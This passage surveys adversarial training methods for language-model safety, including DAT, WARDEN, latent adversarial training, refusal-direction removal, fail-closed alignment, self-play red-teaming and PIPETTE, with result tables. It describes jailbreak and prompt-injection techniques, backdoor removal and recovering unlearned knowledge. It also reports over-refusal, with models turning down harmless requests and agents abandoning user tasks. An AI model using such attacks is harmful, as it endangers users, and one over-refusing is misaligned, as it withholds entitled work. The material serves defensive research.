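MixAT rewrites requests using only PAP's 40 persuasion strategies. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that models fail on simple changes to a request, such as putting it in the past tense or another language, because the training data cover too little of natural language. If so, a stronger search around each training example would not fix the problem.

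Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) uses a diffusion language model to find more varied prompts. Most language models write from left to right, so they cannot easily work backwards from an answer to a prompt. A diffusion language model can fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can take a harmful answer and propose many plausible prompts for it.

For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 candidate prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they wanted to protect. They then trained the model on these 1,600 prompts with an embedding attack like CAT's, but limited by the number of steps instead of a radius. They replaced the usual utility loss with a penalty for departing from the original model's answers to ordinary requests.

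They also prove a bound. If the size of the loss is at most $M$, and the diffusion model's prompts differ from natural ones by an average total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ (the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any set of prompts), then

$$|R_{\text{natural}} - R_{\text{diffusion}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

where each $R$ is the average worst-case loss on that kind of prompt. For $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two averages differ by at most 1. The bound explains why realistic prompts should help, but it doesn't cover the experiment. Nobody measured $\varepsilon$, and keeping the 16 most effective prompts changes the distribution to which the bound applies. The away loss also has no lower limit, so no finite $M$ exists unless the developer caps it.

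The tests used 100 harmful behaviours. The "random variation" attack tries many random changes to a request, such as shuffling the letters inside words, changing capitalisation and altering single characters. "Diffusion prompts" are new prompts from the same kind of generator that DAT uses in training. MixAT here is the version with GCG.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Random variation | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest score |
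|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| | CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| | MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| | DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| | CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| | MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| | DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

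DAT has by far the lowest rate in the "any attack" column, but almost all of its advantage comes from diffusion prompts, the only test attack that resembles its training data. MixAT did about as well against the other attacks. The comparison also omits past-tense requests and translations, the failures that motivated DAT. The results show a serious weakness in CAT and MixAT, which fluent and varied prompts broke at least three-quarters of the time, but they are weaker evidence that DAT would resist unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

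An ablation shows that DAT needs both of its parts. When Llama 3 was trained on the diffusion prompts without the embedding attack, new diffusion prompts succeeded 23% of the time, less often than with full DAT, but random variation succeeded 88% of the time. With the embedding attack, random variation never succeeded.

Robustness depended on both the variety and the quality of the training prompts. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of diffusion prompts on Llama 3 fell from 54% to 22%, while the model's XSTest score stayed near 40%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts for each behaviour left the success rate at 61%, worse than training on a single effective one, so more data help little unless the prompts expose a weakness.

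### WARDEN: more weight on the worst cases

CAT, CAPO and MixAT average the loss over the harmful examples in a batch. If the model resists most attacks, a few remaining failures can have little effect on that average. WARDEN, which Zhang, Birrell and colleagues published in May 2026, gives the failures more weight. At a given strength of reweighting, it replaces the average of the losses $L_1, \dots, L_n$ with

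$$\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)$$

up to a constant. Each example then affects the update in proportion to $e^{L_i/\tau}$. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. An ordinary average gives the last one 25% of the weight. With $\tau = 10$ it gets about 29%, and with $\tau = 1$ it gets about 71%. One version of WARDEN learns $\tau$ along with the model, while another calculates it afresh at each update from a limit on how far the weights may depart from equality.

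WARDEN changes neither the attack nor the data, so developers can add it to any of the three methods. The table gives the success rate on 40 harmful requests, averaged over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The last column gives the share of the 40 short harmless commands that the model answered.

| Model and base method | Version of WARDEN | Average attack success rate, before → after | Harmless commands answered, before → after |
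|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | Learned | 7.50% → 3.88% | 90% → 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | Calculated | 22.62% → 12.13% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | Learned | 1.25% → 0.00% | 97.5% → 100% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | Learned | 10.00% → 5.62% | 100% → 95% |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | Calculated | 44.12% → 20.63% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | Calculated | 10.63% → 6.50% | 97.5% → 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | Learned | 6.25% → 0.00% | 100% → 65% |
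| Llama 3 8B, CAT | Calculated | 6.25% → 4.50% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | Learned | 3.13% → 1.25% | 90% → 100% |

Adding WARDEN to CAPO halved the attack success rate on Mistral with almost no increase in refusals, which is impressive. On Zephyr, it cut the rate by a similar proportion, but the model then refused more than half of the harmless commands. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues say utility was generally preserved, and they discuss the refusals on Llama 3 but not the larger increase on Zephyr. The gains are tiny where the base method was already strong. For example, MixAT's improvement on Llama 3 comes entirely from three fewer successful GCG attacks out of 40.

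The strength of the reweighting has to suit the batch. On Mistral with CAPO, the average attack success rate was 20.6% with a calculated strength, 36.9% with a learned strength, and 53.6% with a constant strength, which was worse than no reweighting. Letting the weights become too unequal also reduced robustness, probably because a few examples then dominated training.

The tests leave out PAIR and other attacks in which a model rewrites the request, although these were CAT's main weakness. They also leave out XSTest, whose harmless requests are harder than short commands to tell from harmful ones. WARDEN can give more weight only to failures that the training attack has found, and Zhang, Birrell and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting the training examples does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

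### How firm the measurements are

Results for the same method vary a good deal between papers. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against the Zephyr model trained with CAT and 40% or 60% of the time against the R2D2 model (the paper gives both figures in different places). Dékány and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with PAIR succeeding 42.5% of the time against the released CAT model and 7.5% against the R2D2 model. The choice and settings of the model that rewrites PAIR's requests may explain some of the difference.

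Results also vary between training runs of the same method. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tested two Llama 3 models trained with CAT, one already released and one that they trained with public code. GCG succeeded on 1 of 40 requests against the released model and on 9 of 40 against the other. That gap is larger than many of the improvements of one method over another. The released model also answered fewer harmless commands, 85% compared with 100%, so the two runs may have ended at different points on the trade-off between robustness and helpfulness.

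Automatic judges add further error. The HarmBench judge disagrees with human labels about 7% of the time, which is higher than many of the attack success rates measured after training. XSTest scores also depend on the scoring method. Dékány and colleagues measured 98% for the original Llama 3 model, while Hu and colleagues measured 66%, so only comparisons within one paper are reliable.

Testing only one answer per prompt can also miss failures. Dékány and colleagues sampled ten answers to each harmful request from their Llama 3 model. Increasing the sampling randomness barely changed the average attack success rate, but it made at least one harmful answer among the ten more likely. An attacker who can repeat a request therefore has a higher chance of success than the average rate.

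The experiments all used open models with 2 to 32 billion weights, usually trained with LoRA. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the computing power to try models of 70 billion weights or more. Dékány and colleagues found that MixAT's training cost grew roughly in line with model size, reaching about $53 for the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, so cost alone should not prevent tests on larger models.

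## Training experiments with perturbed hidden activations

CAT and MixAT perturb a request's token embeddings, the first of the model's internal values. Each later layer reads a vector for every token and adds its result to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the residual stream partway through the network and trains the model to behave well despite the change.

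The argument for latent adversarial training (LAT) is that very different prompts can produce similar internal states. For example, a role-play prompt and a gibberish suffix share little as text, but both may work by causing the later layers to process a harmful request as if it were harmless. An attack that edits the hidden activations directly can produce this state without finding either prompt. However, it can also produce states that no text would, so LAT may partly train the model to resist impossible attacks.

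### Untargeted attacks

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used LAT against failures that the developer has not foreseen. They did not assume that real attackers could reach the hidden activations. If $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen layer for input $x$, and $y$ is the correct output, training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} -\log p_\theta\big(y \mid a(x)+\delta\big)\Big]$$

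This is the min-max problem from image classification, but with the perturbation applied to hidden activations instead of the input. The attack is untargeted, meaning it lowers the probability of the correct output without aiming for a particular wrong one.

On ImageNet, LAT gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness than adversarial training on pixels, when tested against 18 kinds of attack not used in training. The results on text were weaker. On the injury data from Ziegler's group, LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to human-written attacks by only about 1% more than training with embedding attacks did. Casper and colleagues also planted backdoors in Llama 2 7B and tried to remove them without using the triggers. LAT did better than training with embedding attacks on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings of both methods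 strengthened the backdoors. LAT's results were also sensitive to which layer was perturbed. The experiments did not include jailbreaks.

### Targeted attacks and jailbreaks

An untargeted attack can succeed by making the model produce nonsense. Suppose a model has three possible replies to a harmful request: a refusal, a harmful answer and gibberish. One perturbation changes their probabilities to 1%, 1% and 98%, and another changes them to 10%, 85% and 5%. An untargeted attacker prefers the first because it makes the refusal less likely, so training mostly teaches the model not to produce gibberish.

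Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the attack at a specific harmful answer $\hat{y}$. With $y$ as the refusal, their attacker minimises

$$-\log p_\theta\big(\hat{y} \mid a(x)+\delta\big) \;-\; \log\Big(1-p_\theta\big(y \mid a(x)+\delta\big)\Big)$$

This loss is 4.6 for the first perturbation and 0.3 for the second, so a targeted attacker chooses the second. The model then minimises the same expression with the two answers exchanged, plus a term for ordinary requests:

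$$-\log p_\theta\big(y \mid a(x)+\delta\big) \;-\; \log\Big(1-p_\theta\big(\hat{y} \mid a(x)+\delta\big)\Big) \;+\; L_{\text{benign}}$$

The first two terms are the toward and away losses, and the away loss has the same form as in R2D2. The last term is either the usual utility loss or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions; the penalty generally worked better. The attacker perturbs four layers, each within its own radius, and only at the token positions of the prompt.

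The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three training runs. The adversarial version combines hidden-layer attacks with embedding attacks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. A many-shot attack fills a long prompt with examples of compliance.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
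| PAIR success rate | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling success rate | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG success rate | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG success rate | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Training computation (refusal training = 1) | – | 1 | 9 |

Neither attack used in training was written text, so every jailbreak in the table was new to the model. Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement on three of the four jailbreaks, but it made PAIR more successful. Adding the attacks to training reduced PAIR's success rate to less than a quarter of its rate against the refusal-trained model, which is good evidence that the protection carries over to reworded requests.

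The experiment does not show how much of this comes from the hidden layers, because no version of Llama 3 was trained with embedding attacks alone. For Llama 2 7B, training with embedding attacks alone cut PAIR's success from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%, which left little for hidden-layer attacks to improve. The version trained with both was the most robust on average, but its MT-Bench score was 0.586 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.622 for embedding attacks alone. It matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure and used about a thirty-sixth of the processor time.

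Aiming the attack at a harmful answer seems to help. When Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the targeted attack with an untargeted one, the model lost less general ability but was much more vulnerable to GCG and prefilling. The absolute success rates are less certain than such comparisons. GCG's success rate against the original Llama 3 was 19.7% according to one automatic judge and 59.6% according to the HarmBench judge. The team could still manually jailbreak the trained model by presenting a dangerous request as part of a history question.

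### Backdoors

Some backdoors planted by Hubinger's group survived ordinary adversarial training. LAT might remove such backdoors, because a latent attacker does not need to find the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmfully when a prompt contained a secret keyword. With and without targeted LAT, they fine-tuned each model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a preference loss as CAPO does. The training data contained neither the triggers nor the answers the models gave when triggered.

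A separate model scored the replies, with higher scores for safer ones. Results for three of the backdoors were as follows:

| Backdoor | Original, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

LAT weakened the backdoors far more than DPO alone did. Replies still scored lower with the trigger than without it, especially for backdoor C, which suggests that some of the behaviour survived. MMLU scores usually fell by less than a point compared with DPO alone, though one model lost 2.3 points.

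The paper overstates its result when it suggests that LAT solves the problem Hubinger's group raised. The experiment did not include that group's models, and the developers knew roughly what the backdoors did. Targeted LAT cannot target a hidden behaviour that nobody suspects, because the attacker needs a specific behaviour to elicit. Untargeted LAT does not need one, but it sometimes strengthened backdoors.

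### Unlearned knowledge

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse. In latent adversarial training (LAT), an attacker perturbs the activations so that the model reproduces the unwanted text, and the developer trains the model not to reproduce it even when perturbed. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on Zephyr 7B with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where random guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 62.5%. An unlearning method that raises the loss on dangerous texts reduced this to 37.4%, and adding LAT reduced it to 26.9%.

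After the team retrained the models on two of the removed texts, up to 20 times, the biology scores rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Across two unlearning methods and two subjects, this brief retraining recovered about 75% of the lost performance without LAT and 60% with it. LAT made the removed knowledge harder to recover, but much of it was still in the weights. This is a serious limitation for open models, because users can retrain them.

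### Cheaper attacks for classifiers

Eight PGD steps through the whole model account for about two-thirds of the computation in LAT. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation by running the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed. They reduced it further by freezing the model's weights and training only a small correction to the hidden activations at one layer.

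The tests used classifiers built on language models, for tasks such as spam detection, rather than chat models. Compared with LAT on all the weights, the method used 29.6% less computation per training step on average and trained at most 0.02% as many parameters, but the classifiers were less robust. For film reviews, GCG's success rate rose from 2% with full LAT to 15% with the method on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 10% to 26% on Qwen2.5 3B. The success rate of random suffixes against the Qwen classifier rose from 6% to 38%.

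Robustness depended on which neurons were removed when computing the training attacks. With a third model, Pythia 1.4B, training on attacks computed with the full network resulted in a GCG success rate of 26%. The rate rose to 33% when the attacks were computed without the quarter of neurons that contributed least to the loss, and to 95% without a random quarter. A poor training attack can leave the model almost unprotected, as in one-step training of image classifiers.

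He and colleagues also found that correcting only the last token is not enough, because attention in later layers carries the attack over from earlier tokens. When they corrected the last 20 tokens instead of one, GCG's success rate on Pythia fell from 61% to 26%.

### Removing the refusal direction

The search can also be left out altogether if one perturbation works for most requests. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, take this perturbation from earlier work on how chat models refuse. They average the residual stream over harmful requests, subtract the average over harmless ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the refusal direction $\hat{r}$. To remove it from an activation $h$, they compute

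$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top h$$

In two dimensions, if the average activations are $(5, 2)$ for harmful requests and $(1, 2)$ for harmless ones, the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$. Removing the component along this direction moves a harmful request's activation from $(6, 3)$ to $(0, 3)$, which erases the part that marked it as harmful and leaves the rest unchanged.

Jailbreaks also appear to suppress the refusal direction. In three models, successful prompts from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates all shifted activations away from it. When Yu and colleagues restored the activations' component along this direction while the model was answering, the attacks almost entirely stopped working, which is good evidence that they depended on suppressing it. The evidence is weaker for their claim that removing the direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, because they compared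 it only with 99 random directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction will seldom affect refusal much.

Their method, ReFAT, works as follows:

1. After every four updates, compute the refusal direction at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.
2. For a randomly chosen share of the harmful requests, remove the direction at every layer.
3. Train the model to refuse all the harmful requests, with or without the direction, and to answer the harmless ones normally.

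After training, the model runs with nothing removed from its activations. ReFAT needs about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per update, compared with 11 of each for CAT and LAT. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three automatic judges. For each model, all trained versions except LAT used the same refusal data.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
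|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
| | Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| | CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 96.6% |
| | LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 98.0% |
| | ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| | Refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% | 88.4% |
| | CAT | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% | 83.6% |
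| | ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 88.4% |

Refusal training barely reduced GCG's success rate, while ReFAT cut it by half or more without training on any written attacks. ReFAT was also the best defence against PAIR on both models and on Gemma 7B. MT-Bench scores after ReFAT stayed within 0.3 points of the original models' scores. The attacks that still worked often made the model respond in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues attribute this to computing the refusal direction from ordinary English requests, and suggest using more varied requests.

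### Fail-closed alignment

A model trained with ReFAT might still depend on a single direction, only a different one. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, published in February, try to build in several. Their method finds a direction whose removal stops the model refusing, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the next direction and removes both, and so on for ten rounds. In round $k$, the model works with

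$$h' = h - Q_kQ_k^\top h$$

where the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far. A penalty keeps the answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

On Llama 3, removing all ten directions after training raised the success rate of plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. The rate reached 97% in a comparison version that removed only the newest direction in each round of training. Removing the earlier directions during training therefore taught the model to refuse without them. The ten directions may not be ten separate mechanisms, since the last five were hardly active on harmful requests.

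Coalson and Hong then compared several methods on five models with 2 to 14 billion weights. They ran GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN anew against each trained model, and also used human-written templates, persuasive rewrites and FlipAttack, which scrambles the word order. They could not reliably reproduce ReFAT's results, so they used DeepRefusal instead, a related method that removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens and also trains on prefilled answers. The figures are averages over the five models.

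| Training | GCG | PAIR | All six attacks | Harmless XSTest requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.2% | 23.9% | 28.4% | 92.4% | 6.6 |
| Refusal after a harmful opening | 17.3% | 12.1% | 11.1% | 58.8% | 4.9 |
| CAT | 6.0% | 17.7% | 4.5% | 46.4% | 5.6 |
| LAT | 2.0% | 9.3% | 2.1% | 61.2% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 6.3% | 10.9% | 3.3% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Fail-closed | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 79.6% | 6.3 |

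All four methods that perturb internal values gave substantial protection against written attacks. Across all six attacks, the difference between fail-closed training and LAT was not statistically significant. Fail-closed training did clearly better on PAIR and over-refusal, but two choices favoured it. Its training data included 200 XSTest requests, while LAT used general conversations. Coalson and Hong also picked the best of its ten checkpoints by testing them on held-out requests with five of the six attack types.

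These results also cast doubt on the low over-refusal in the ReFAT comparison. On XSTest, Yu's group measured 98.0% compliance for LAT on Llama 3 and 96.6% for CAT, while Coalson and Hong measured 60% and 18%. Yu's group used judges trained to detect harmful output, which may have counted polite refusals as acceptable answers. Coalson and Hong searched for refusal phrases instead. ReFAT's training data also included 150 XSTest requests, so its effect on other borderline questions is uncertain.

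Models that resisted written attacks did not always resist removal of their refusal direction, and vice versa. The Llama 3 model trained with LAT complied with 51.5% of harmful requests when Coalson and Hong removed its refusal direction, but the six written attacks succeeded only 2% of the time on average. Removing the direction from Gemma 2 9B had no effect after LAT, but PAIR still succeeded 17.5% of the time. Developers therefore cannot rely on activation tests alone to predict how a model will handle prompts.

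Some written attacks also remained effective after fail-closed training. FlipAttack succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0% after LAT. On Llama 3, prefilling succeeded at least 83.5% of the time, even though the model resisted nearly every attack in the main comparison. When attackers could try up to 7,200 random variations of each request, they eventually succeeded on 14% of requests against the fail-closed Llama 2 7B and 12% against the fail-closed Gemma 2 2B, compared with 20% and 10% after LAT.

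## Training experiments with learned attackers

A learned attacker is a language model trained to write attacks. What it learns on one request helps it with the next, whereas GCG and embedding attacks start from scratch each time. Learned attackers also work against agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or a web browser. Gradient-based attacks don't directly apply to agents, because an agent alternates between writing text and running tools, and gradients can't pass through the tools.

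Developers train the attacker by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more probable. Many recent methods use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which works as follows:

1. The attacker writes a group of candidate attacks for one task.
2. The target model responds to each, and a script or another model gives a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
3. Each candidate's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
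4. The update makes candidates with positive scores more probable and the others less probable.

If 4 of 16 candidates succeed, each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the attacker learns nothing. An attacker far too weak for its target therefore never improves. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker alone first so that the defender does not dominate later.

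The simplest way to use a learned attacker is to run it once against the original model and train the defender on every attack that worked. The attacker and defender can also take turns learning, as in MAGIC, a method that *DARWIN* (2026) describes. Or they can learn at the same time, which is called self-play.

### Self-play between attacker and defender

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had a single model play both attacker and defender. In each round, the attacker rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look harmful, and the defender replies. Other models then judge whether the reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal.

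The defender gains or loses one amount for avoiding harm and another for refusing when it should. The attacker receives the opposite. If each amount is one point, the main cases are:

| Request | Defender's reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

On an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests, a defender that refuses everything averages one point, and one that refuses only the harmful requests averages two. The attacker is also rewarded for provoking needless refusals, so it searches for them as actively as it searches for harmful answers. The utility loss in R2D2 and CAT instead uses ordinary conversations that were not selected to provoke refusals.

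Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified game in which a plain refusal earns zero reward. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender's reply to every prompt earns a reward of at least zero, which counts as safe. If some prompt led to a negative reward, the attacker would use it, and the defender could then do better by always refusing. The guarantee depends on how accurately the reward model judges safety, and a defender that refuses every prompt also satisfies it. Real training may never reach an equilibrium, since the two players can cycle through strategies without settling.

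The experiments covered five models with 3 to 14 billion weights and updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. On models that already had safety training, self-play cut attack success by up to 95% across 14 safety tests. The self-play models were also substantially more robust than models trained on a fixed set of attacks.

Self-play also made the attacks 17.8% more diverse, by a measure of similarity in meaning, than training an attacker against a frozen defender. The attacker trained against a frozen defender drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever request it started from. The same attack keeps working on a frozen defender, so training doesn't push the attacker to find others. The defenders trained with self-play seldom refused harmless requests, but the game reward alone could lower the quality of ordinary conversation, so Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned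 the model on its own answers.

Other self-play experiments report similar gains. In *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), a defender built on a Qwen model reduced attack success by 68.3% and 52.6% on two sets of harmful requests from outside its training. However, *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) acknowledges that the variety of attacks in self-play still depends on the harmful goals supplied at the start and on what the base model can generate.

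Training an attacker against several defenders can widen its range of attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *GPT-Red* to keep the attacker from specialising in the quirks of one model. Their attacker can test drafts on a defender before submitting one, and it gets no reward for changes that a real attacker could not make. The defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the original task. OpenAI used the attacker in training GPT-5.6, though Wallace and colleagues still call robustness "far from solved".

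### More attacks, less protection

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker that breaks more tasks supplies better training data for prompt injection. It used two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which both train an attacker with GRPO. Each attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model acting as an agent, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

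The team then trained one copy of the agent on each collection by reinforcement learning. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from another benchmark, using one fixed attack and two search methods that could make about 250 attempts per task. Under whichever attack worked best, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection carried out the attacker's instruction in 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

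He and colleagues think the larger collection contained many rewordings of a few techniques, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished or presenting the attacker's goal as an item on a to-do list. An attacker rewarded only for success can find one technique that works and reuse it across tasks. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but in wording rather than technique. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their attacker satisfied its diversity reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

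### A reward for new techniques

PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward for techniques it has not used before. A language model first describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An embedding model turns the descriptions into vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $X$. The method then looks for a small dictionary $D$ of basic techniques that can reproduce all of them:

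$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma\rVert_F^2 + \alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ gives the amount of each technique in each attack. The first term penalises poor reproduction of the attacks, and the second keeps most entries of $\Gamma$ at zero, so that each attack is made up of only a few techniques. The dictionary has 32 entries.

Another language model grades how completely the closest known techniques explain a new attack, and this grade, $E$, is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The extra reward is $1-E$ if the attack succeeds and zero if it fails, so a successful rewording with $E = 1$ earns nothing extra. The method rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old techniques, so the attacker cannot gain extra reward by returning to them.

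The table compares the three attackers. "Hijacked" is the share of the 40 test tasks on which the best attack succeeded, and "clean" is the share of 97 tasks that the agent completed with no attack. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the agent learns to copy the actions it took when the same task contained no injection. RL is reinforcement learning.

| Model | Attacker | Practice tasks broken | Hijacked after RL | Hijacked after SFT | Clean after RL | Clean after SFT |
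|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (61.9% clean before training) | RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 27.5% | 15.0% | 54.6% | 49.5% |
| | PISmith | 68.8% | 47.5% | 12.5% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| | PIPETTE | 70.5% | 20.0% | 2.5% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (40.2% clean before training) | RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
| | PISmith | 27.3% | 27.5% | 20.0% | 25.8% | 16.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 41.1% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 35.1% | 29.9% |

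The comparison between PISmith and RL-Hammer is weaker evidence than it first appears. Training on PISmith's attacks produced the less robust agent in three of the four settings, but the gap between the agents was eight tasks in one setting and only one or two in the others. In the setting with the eight-task gap, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks also finished more clean tasks, so the two agents may differ partly in how they balance robustness and helpfulness. Still, the results show that training on attacks that break twice as many tasks does not necessarily improve the defence.

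PIPETTE's results are better evidence that variety in attacks helps. Its attacks produced the most robust agent in all four settings and the highest clean score in three, so a different balance between robustness and clean performance is unlikely to explain the gain. On Qwen3-4B, its collection also explained an unseen type of attack better, with an average grade of about 0.60 compared with 0.20 for RL-Hammer's. But PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. He and colleagues have not checked the grading model against human judgement, and they do not claim that a narrow range of techniques is the only cause of the gap.

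The test was small, with 40 tasks that the team chose because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B, so the rates apply to known weak spots. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises buyers of AI products to ask how many distinct techniques a vendor's testing covered, not how many attacks worked.

### Rewarding the user's task as well as safety

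An agent can avoid every injection by stopping as soon as it sees suspicious text, but then it doesn't finish the user's task. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seems to encourage similar behavior. After SFT on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama 3.1 8B completed 15.5% of clean tasks, down from 40.2%. *DARWIN* leaves the chat model unchanged and trains a separate filter, partly to avoid such losses.

The reinforcement learning in these experiments gives a reward of 1 only if the agent finishes the user's task and does not carry out the attacker's, so an agent that gives up gets no reward. Training with this reward preserved at least five more points of clean performance than SFT in five of the six comparisons in the table above, but it gave less protection from hijacking in all six. The reward is also coarse, because giving up and obeying the attacker both score zero, although the two mistakes need different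 corrections.

PIPETTE's own defensive training adds two signals. The agent earns a reward for checking, before each action, whether the latest data contains an instruction and whether the planned action serves the user's request. The second signal applies to single tokens:

$$r(y_j) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid \text{context},\ \text{“ignore the injection”})}{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid \text{context},\ \text{“follow the injection”})}$$

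The agent writes its answer without either hint, and the developer then calculates how probable each token $y_j$ would have been under each hint. A token with probability 0.6 under the first hint and 0.1 under the second gets $\log(0.6/0.1) = \log 6$, or about 1.8, so training reinforces it. The developer can supply the hints during training because they know exactly where the injection is, and the deployed agent does not need them.

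The table shows how adding each signal affects Qwen3-4B under a fixed attack that imitates chat-template markers.

| Training on PIPETTE's attacks | Hijacked | User's task finished under attack | Clean tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reward for the outcome only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With checks before each action | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With checks and token rewards | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

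The outcome reward provides nearly all the protection, and the checks mainly help the agent keep working under attack. Clean performance ranges from 59.8% to 64.9% across the versions, a difference of five tasks out of 97. This is too small to rank the versions, but the results do rule out a large loss.

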